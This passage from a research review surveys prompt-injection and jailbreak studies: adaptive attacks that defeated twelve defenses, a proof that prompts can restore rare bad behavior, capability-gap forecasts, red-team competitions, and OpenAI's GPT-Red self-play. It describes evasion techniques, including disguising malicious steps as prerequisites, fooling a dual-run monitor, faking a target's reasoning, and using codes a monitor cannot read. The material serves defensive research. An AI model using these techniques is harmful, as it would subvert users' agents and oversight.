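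The search attack develops new messages from a pool of earlier ones, including some that are unusual rather than high-scoring. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection from the pool, along with feedback on how those messages did, and writes eight new ones. A critic model rates every attempt from 1 to 10, because pass or fail alone would not show which failed attempts came closer to working. The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

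The table gives the results of the automated attacks. They come from different benchmarks and target models, so they do not rank the defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
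| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
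| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In static tests, attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Both defenses remind the model what the user wants. The search attack got around them by presenting the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so reminding the agent of that task didn't help.

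Static attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a separate test of the same model with a different attacker, trained by reinforcement learning. Template attacks almost never succeeded in that test, but some of the learned attacks did. The paper's explanation is that an attacker that keeps learning will produce messages unlike any in a fixed training set.

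Filters failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text, and some filters already do. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defense, but 39% with either the Protect AI or PIGuard filter.

The attacks on the last two defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, show most clearly how an attacker adapts. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early messages all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined these into one that exploited details of the mechanism. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that the agent takes in both runs, since an injection probably caused them. The search still reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing about this check, because some of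 its messages happened to trigger the action only when the user's request was present. Once the attacker knew how the check worked, it soon wrote text that told the agent to act differently in the two runs.

The defenses slowed the attacks a little. Among successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. The training that turns Llama 3.3 70B into Meta SecAlign raised the median from 14 to 37. But an attacker who can make 14 queries can usually make 37.

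People did better than the automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, and at least one person succeeded on every one. The comparison favored people, though, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

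The competition also recorded how often individual submissions worked, and by this measure the defenses varied in effect, even though all were eventually broken. On the one task used to test MELON, the defense cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, but the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% for GPT-5 with little reasoning. On another task, Spotlighting seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to attack, raising the rate from 28.8% to 43.7%. The numbers are noisy because the entrants varied in skill and did not know which systems had a defense. Still, a 28-fold drop means that attackers need many more attempts to succeed.

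### How far the result reaches

Most of the twelve defenses came from academic papers, and the three that trained the model (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) relied on attacks prepared in advance or produced by weak methods. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same approach had already failed for image classifiers. Generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did make image classifiers robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. The failure of these three defenses is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains against a strong attacker that keeps adapting, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

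The study also left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such agents can handle only a limited set of tasks. Even so, the result applies only to defenses that rely on a model to resist or recognize bad text.

GPT-5 Mini held up best of the models in the study. The search succeeded against it in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, but 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break it too. They may well be right, since results varied a lot from run to run and most searches stalled after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting the search several times would probably help, though they did not test this.

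Later tests mostly support this view. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defense that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), broke all eight injection defenses it tested, with success rates above 50%.

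Another objection is to the assumption that attackers have plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues make this assumption and say they are testing whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. The assumption is conventional in security testing and isn't meant to predict what criminals will spend. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have budgets and choose the most profitable attacks, so a defense could protect a system by making attacks expensive as well as by making them fail. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) takes the same position and limits every attack to a fixed number of queries, to reflect their cost and the risk of detection.

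I give this objection less weight because the median successful search took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

An amateur could easily run a search of that size. The attacker's access is a better reason for caution. The search received the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attacks used the probabilities behind the target's replies, which outsiders often can't get. Someone who plants text on a web page may never see how the victim's agent responded, and would need a similar system to practice on.

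Some developers of defenses have since changed how they test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers six adaptive attacks, including TAP and a genetic search. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense against prompt injection, describes an attempt to break that defense with an attacker that learns from rewards. In most set-ups the attacker's reward stayed at zero throughout because of the sparse-reward problem. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. That reading is right, but it also shows how hard it is for a defender to demonstrate robustness.

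### A proof that some prompt will work

Experiments can only show that particular defenses failed. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) try to prove the more general claim that if training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

They score each sentence for a behavior, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two parts:

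P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. One can picture the components as the rude and polite parts of the training data. Safety training makes α small.

The proof requires two assumptions about the bad component, P₋. First, its average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Second, it remains distinguishable from the good component, P₊, as a text drawn from P₋ grows. This means that, however long the text already is, the logarithm of the ratio of the next sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ is more than β on average.

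A prompt changes the balance between the components in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. After a prompt s, the odds in favor of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If the prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋, each one multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. The odds may start out tiny, but repeated multiplication overcomes any fixed starting point. Once the bad component dominates, the model behaves much as that component would. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

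(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 more. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate, which are 5 to 20 for β in Llama models and 18 to 30 for log(1/α), putting α below one in 60 million. If the assumptions hold, defenders are in a poor position, because an attacker can overcome a huge reduction in bad behavior with very little extra text.

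Some common safeguards force the attacker to write more but do not change the conclusion. A protective system prompt requires extra text in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals also lengthen the attack, because they become part of the text the model reads and favor the good component. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the attack.

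Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences to prompt the original. A few sentences made the original disagreeable too, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The assumption that bad behavior has some nonzero probability is easy to accept, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The proof depends more on the assumption about distinguishability, which is easier to doubt. A model could learn that a run of hostile sentences from a user usually comes before a refusal. Such a prompt would then be fairly likely under the good component too, so the ratio would stop growing and the proof would not apply. Wolf and colleagues discuss cases where β shrinks as the text gets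 longer, which changes the formula, and they leave open whether real models divide into components this way.

They list other limits too. The theorem covers only the next sentence, whereas a useful set of dangerous instructions is much longer. It assumes that every sentence has a single correct score. And since a better-trained model requires a longer prompt, a cap on prompt length could in theory protect it. The experiments tested mild behaviors, such as disagreeableness, on a model from 2023. The prompts worked by accumulating examples of bad behavior rather than by giving the model a reason to comply.

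Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the same model before safety training. If this held more widely, it would be bad news for defenders. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that an attacker can shift the model's distribution of replies by a limited amount, and proves that a jailbreak then exists with high probability unless the replies are already deep inside the safe region. Both theorems apply to real models only to the extent that their assumptions describe those models accurately, and neither theorem can prove that they do.

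### Using new models against old ones

Hagendorff and colleagues also argue that each new generation of models gives attackers a better tool against the models already in use. Developers train models to reason and plan, and the same skills help one model manipulate another. They call this effect "alignment regression" and warn that it could make AI systems as a whole less secure as the technology improves. This could happen even if every new model were harder to jailbreak than the one before.

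Their experiment supports the first step, because reasoning models given a single set of instructions jailbroke most of their targets. But it compared models available at about the same time, so the trend across generations is an inference. Capability alone was not enough, because one of the four attackers, Qwen3 235B, mostly failed after repeatedly revealing its tactics or losing track of its role. Results also varied widely by target, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer on 2.86% of the test goals, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

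A simple fix also worked surprisingly well. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if the user had asked for something harmful at any point in the conversation. Only five of 900 messages from the attacker DeepSeek-R1 then produced a jailbreak. This is an early result by the standards of Nasr and colleagues, since nobody redesigned the attack to get around the instruction. Hagendorff and colleagues also did not measure how many harmless requests the instruction would block.

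Alignment regression is most worrying for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its own model can add safeguards to it or retire it when stronger attackers appear. The argument also applies much less to the newest models, which face attackers that are about as strong as they are, or weaker.

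## The view that more capable models outgrow their attackers

A model that understands what a user is really after should be harder to fool, and models get better at this with each generation. On that reasoning, persuasive attacks will fade as models improve, even if nobody invents a better defense. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, even imagines systems that nobody can jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the scenario offers no experiments to support this, but their own study provides some experimental support, at least for attacks of the kind a person might write.

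### When the target is the stronger model

Panfilov and colleagues paired 22 attacker models with 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. The attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The targets were models from the same families and closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so comparing unmodified models would partly have measured how often they refuse. The researchers removed the refusals by training each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples. The training changed no model's score on the study's main benchmark by more than four percentage points, but it often caused attackers to answer the forbidden request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target. The researchers added training on ordinary instructions to counter this.

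The attackers used four methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, and PAP, which rewords a request with persuasion techniques from a fixed list. They had at most 25 tries at each of 50 requests from HarmBench. Each pair's result is the success rate of its most successful method, so the figures reflect a fairly determined attacker.

The study measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law, on which guessing scores about 0.11. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. The attacker model also judged the target's replies and gave itself feedback, but when the researchers used better judges instead, success over 25 tries stayed about the same.

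The highest success rate against a target declined slowly as the target's score rose to about 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and fell steeply beyond that. The researchers repeated part of the study with PAIR on ClearHarm, a list of unambiguously harmful requests. Every attacker succeeded more often, but the pattern was the same, so it is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

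### Turning the gap into a forecast

A success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line fits it badly. Panfilov and colleagues convert both success rates and exam scores to logits. The logit of a number p between 0 and 1 is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.39 at 0.80 and 2.94 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The capability gap is then

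gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

which is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. The researchers fitted a line for each target, relating the logit of the ASR to this gap. For forecasting they use a median line:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The forecast treats a human attacker as a model that scores 0.898 and never improves. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap in logits is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. The line then gives 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, which corresponds to a success rate of 11%.

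| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.898 | Predicted success within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | 2% |

If this forecast is right, people will gradually stop being useful as testers of new models, and developers will have to rely on automated attackers. But the forecast doesn't account for how people reuse what they learn. A person who finds a trick that works on one request will try it on the others, whereas the attackers in the study started afresh on each.

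The same line predicts that a more capable model may be no safer if attackers improve too. An attacker at 0.80 has a predicted success rate of 20% against a new target at 0.85. If attackers later reach 0.90 and the newest target reaches 0.927, the gap is the same and the predicted rate is still 20%. But the predicted success rate against the old target, still in service at 0.85, rises from 20% to 50% because it now faces an attacker at 0.90.

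Panfilov and colleagues accordingly advise companies to retest the systems they already run whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

### How far attackers trail the frontier

An outsider who wants a capable attacker model can download one. Removing its refusals takes little work, since 1,500 training examples were enough. The capability gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a reasonable guide to a newly released closed model's lead over attackers.

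Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag was longer on two narrower tests, at about seven months on visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has also measured how far open models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, about $46 with the best open model and just over a dollar with another open model. But the slightly later *UK AISI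 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with UK AISI's US counterpart, found that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model released in July, performed well below the newest frontier models.

None of these tests measures how well a model writes attacks, so they support only a rough estimate. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of eight points on this index since January 2026, and it estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. If both figures hold, the best open-weight model will match today's leading closed model in about seven months and be six points ahead of it in a year.

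Attackers may not have to wait for open-weight models, since some of the reasoning models Hagendorff and colleagues used as attackers were closed.

Attackers are improving, so the forecast for a fixed attacker applies only to people who work without AI help. The curve implies that attacks will succeed at roughly the same rate against each new generation of closed models, and increasingly often against a model already in service.

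### Weak points in the curve

Four early Llama models don't fit the pattern. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3 model resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. In the separate fit for the smallest Llama 2, an equally capable attacker succeeds about 2% of the time, compared with about 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. The capability gap is zero in both cases, so the difference must come from something other than general ability.

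Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training made Llama 2 and the small Llama 3 model harder to attack than the general trend predicts. Llama 2 was notorious for refusing harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. A developer can evidently make a weak model hard to attack, though in Llama 2's case this was partly by making it less useful.

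The forecast line also looks too optimistic next to the fits for individual targets. Its constant of −0.79 produces the 31% at equal ability. Excluding the four early Llama models leaves 23 published fits, 19 of which have a positive constant, meaning that an equally capable attacker succeeds more than half the time. A line with the median slope and constant of those fits (1.45 and 1.23) would put the human attacker's success rate at 77% against an equal target and 53% against one at 0.95. Success still falls as targets improve, but against a target at 0.98 it would be 22%, compared with 2% on the forecast line.

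The evidence is mixed for closed models, which are the most relevant to a forecast. A curve based only on Qwen2.5 targets came close to the success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, but the individual fits for several of those models are loose. The gap explains 29% of the variation in success against o3 and 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 82% against Qwen2.5-32B. These closed models also have some of the flattest slopes in the study, so success would fall more slowly against them than the forecast line implies.

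The forecast has a further problem at the top of the scale, where it matters most. Frontier models now score above 0.90 on MMLU-Pro. Near the ceiling, a few questions change the logit a lot, and some of those questions may be badly written. Moving from 0.95 to 0.98, a difference of three questions in a hundred, lowers the predicted success rate from 11% to 2%.

The choice of the logit matters too. Panfilov and colleagues tried other definitions of the gap, and one of them, the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's score to the target's, fitted the data very slightly better. They preferred the logit because they expect it to work better for future models that score near the maximum. That's a sensible guess, but too few of their models scored that high to test it.

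The two definitions lead to different predictions about future models. With the ratio, the gap for an attacker at 0.898 can widen only to −0.11, which it reaches when the target answers every question correctly. Predicted success would dip a little below its value at equal ability and then stop falling. The idea that people become nearly powerless against very capable models therefore depends on an assumption about how to extend the curve.

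### Ability or effort

More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models tend to have had more safety training, so either capability or safety training could explain why attacks on them fail more often. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this. They would have preferred to measure targets by something like the computation spent on safety training, but because companies rarely publish that figure, they used the exam score instead.

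One way to separate the two is to compare models of similar ability from different developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that allows this comparison. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents by planting text in the emails, code and web pages the agents read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Competitors saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation could not influence them.

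People broke every model, with success per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between attack success and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, was −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but with so few models, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the benchmark, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its ability.

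This doesn't refute Panfilov and colleagues. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.74, which would be a strong relationship, to +0.29. All but a few of the models were also near the frontier in late 2025, and a trend is harder to see over that narrow range than over the earlier study's, which ran from tiny models to o3. The competition involved prompt injection, and noticing that an instruction comes from the wrong source may require different skills from refusing a harmful request.

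Comparisons within a model family support the view more. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic released all three within two months of each other, so their safety training was probably similar. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage, because nobody had tailored any of those attacks to it.

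The competition also showed no sign that human attackers were running out of ideas, since successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Against Opus 4.5, though, people succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Gray Swan, which runs the competition, had held five more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a comparison with many more models should be possible.

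An earlier Gray Swan competition had almost the same result, with ability explaining about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). UK AISI's own testers saw much larger differences between systems. They needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse that worked across many requests on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a member of the testing team, attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations and extra training to resist attacks.

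His best evidence comes from a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's ability was the same in both cases, but the developer had put far more work into protecting it against biological misuse.

A model can even become much less resistant to harmful requests as it becomes more capable. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compares models before and after they were trained to reason through problems in mathematics, science or code. The training data contained nothing harmful. The models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before the training and between 60% and 95% after it, because their reasoning led them to justify complying. This happened with several training methods, including ones that used only reinforcement learning. Large developers normally add safety training at this stage, so their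 models may not behave this way, but the result is evidence against the idea that better reasoning is enough to make a model safer.

A model's greater capability can also help an attacker. UK AISI points out that an attacker might converse with the model in a code or language that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

The evidence suggests that more capable models resist persuasive attacks better when the training recipe stays the same, but that differences in recipe matter more. A developer who expected the next model to be safer because it is more capable would be relying on the smaller effect.

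### What the gap leaves out

An exam score is a rough measure of an attacker's ability. Social science scores tracked attack success a little better than science and engineering scores did, which hints that attacking depends on a more specific skill. Training or good tools can supply that skill without raising the exam score.

The skill library of Wen and colleagues succeeded far more often than the forecast line predicts. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that wrote its attacks, scores about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.85, the line predicts about a 2% success rate in 25 tries. The library reached 72% on AdvBench in at most ten tries, against mostly recent targets. The request lists and judges differed, and AdvBench is probably the easier list, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

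Training can also help small attackers beat larger models. Burzyński and colleagues' attacker beat a target many times its size, and the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes trained attackers of only 1 billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models. Similarly, UK AISI found that small open models trained to persuade people could rival larger ones, and that this training increased persuasiveness more than size did.

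Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss a jump of this kind. They respond that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. If that remains true, training gives an attacker a temporary lead, and it has to retrain for each new model. Retraining may not be much of an obstacle, given how little Burzyński and colleagues spent on training.

The gap in success rates also doesn't measure how useful a successful attack is. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, since it has to decode a cipher or keep up a role while it works on the problem. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss on five benchmarks and found that it shrinks as models become more capable. Role-play jailbreaks made Claude Haiku 4.5 much less accurate, but reduced the accuracy of Sonnet 4 and stronger models by only single-digit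 percentages. Complex ciphers still hurt the stronger models, though less as capability increased, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks on a more capable model may succeed less often, but when they do succeed, the attacker gets answers close to the model's best.

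## The view that defenders can keep pace by training against their own attackers

Training on a fixed list of attacks mostly teaches a model to resist that list, which helps explain why Nasr and colleagues broke all three of the trained defenses they tested. Supporters of a third view want to replace the list with an attacker that keeps learning. Whenever the model learns to resist one kind of message, the attacker has to find another, and the model then trains on the new messages. A developer can do this privately before release, with more computation than most outsiders have.

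The largest published attempt so far is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the company spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a forerunner that used reinforcement learning to find attacks on OpenAI's browser agent.

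### One round of self-play

In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time, and each learns from its encounters with the other. Suppose the defender is an office agent that has to find a contract in a company's files. One round then goes like this:

1. The training program draws a task and picks a defender from a pool of models.
2. It chooses the one place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send a password file to an outside address. The attacker usually also receives the user's latest message and the original search result.
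3. The attacker writes a draft and tests it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities behind the defender's words and comments from judge models. It can revise and test again until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out, for example because the text doesn't fit the format of a search result. A rejected attack earns nothing.
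5. The program puts the final version into the search result, and the defender carries on from there. The earlier drafts don't count.
6. The program scores both sides. The attacker earns a reward if the agent sent the file. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finding the contract.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A simplified version of the scoring shows why the defender's task matters. Let a be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let t be 1 if the agent finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't. Then

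attacker's reward = a, and defender's reward = t × (1 − a).

The term t makes the defender's reward depend on completing the task, so an agent that stops work whenever it reads something odd earns zero, even though it defeats the attack. Without t, refusing to do anything would be a perfect defense.

Wallace and colleagues built most of these exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web research, email, calendars and programming, so each new kind of work the company trains an agent to do can become a new place to attack it. Some exercises require the attacker to hide its instructions in a picture. In one, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with an outside address printed on it.

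Jailbreak exercises are scored differently, using a rubric that measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters stop the attacker from winning too easily. One rejects messages that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change, and the other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

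### Keeping the attacker from settling on one trick

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks, much as the question-writing model built by Perez and colleagues had in 2022. While one attack keeps working, training doesn't push the attacker to find others. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that it had to examine each one and adapt. When they trained it against nine defenders with fixed parameters, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

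Being able to revise drafts in sequence also helps, and GPT-Red learned to use its queries well. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by asking questions that narrowed down the possible numbers. In another, it wrote a short program to test several wordings at once. It succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more tests.

The best evidence for self-play comes from smaller, controlled experiments on direct prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed model following written instructions, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and a model that learned by self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the third. During that run, the attacker's success rose each time it found a new approach and fell when the defender caught up.

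Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every earlier version of the defender, so it was not just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became very good against the model it practiced on but did worse against others.

### Earlier self-play systems

Other researchers had tried the idea on a smaller scale. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game.

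In game theory, a contest between an attacker and a defender is at equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. At that point, the defender is safe against every attack available to the attacker. A defender that refuses everything never loses, so the attacker's expected winnings at equilibrium must be zero. If some attack still worked on the equilibrium defender, the attacker could switch to it and win more than zero, so the contest would not be at equilibrium.

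The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and nobody can show that training a large model has reached one. It also covers only messages the attacker is able and allowed to write. A model that refuses everything would satisfy it, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the defender is useful. *Safety alignment of LMs via non-cooperative games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two separate models with rewards that need not be exact opposites, which leaves room to reward the defender for being helpful.

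Google took a less symmetrical approach with its Gemini models. *Lessons from defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that adapted to the model, and Google used such attacks to train later versions. Wallace and colleagues group this with earlier work that had narrow goals and few environments. They say their own work improves on that of Liu and colleagues mainly in scale, with far more kinds of task and stronger defenders.

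### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios rebuilt from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. It had kept these scenarios out of GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report in the announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Much of that lead seems to come from practice on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. The human contestants also split their efforts across 13 models, whereas GPT-Red could practice on the one it was about to attack. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and rerunning fixed scenarios can't test for that.

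In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that were also new to GPT-Red. Both could practice and carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Since both had access to the target, GPT-Red's advantage evidently came from its training.

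The attack on the office vending machine is more realistic because it had to work on a live system. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had practiced on a simulation, which an outsider would first have had to build.

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote simple demands to ignore earlier instructions. It later learned to imitate the target's written reasoning, a technique that mattered a great deal for subsequent training. When such an imitation turned up in a search result, the target often treated it as a conclusion it had already reached. The technique worked on a wide range of models, and another research group discovered it independently at about the same time.

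### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, introduces Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so the attacker and defender can adapt to each other only from one release to the next. This is a weaker arrangement than in the controlled experiments, where the two improved together throughout.

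To find out whether GPT-5.6 had only memorized GPT-Red's attacks, Wallace and colleagues tested it on several kinds of material held out of its training. They ranked one set of attacks by how often each had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every test, and 89% in the test where it did best.

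These tests are demanding because training included neither the strongest attacks nor anything from the coding domain. A large share of attacks still worked on at least one of them. The tests show that resistance carries over to GPT-Red's stronger attacks and to new tasks, but because all the attacks came from GPT-Red, they can't show whether it carries over to a different attacker.

Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red generate new attacks against each new model in the competition scenarios. Its success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This figure isn't comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because it is an average over attempts, while the 84% counts scenarios. When they replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, including one that was mistakenly graded as a success.

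The largest reported gain was on the fake-reasoning attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by their source, but without attacks from GPT-Red or its forerunners. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks came from GPT-Red's own family of attackers. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on the sixth, TensorTrust, an older set of attacks from an online game.

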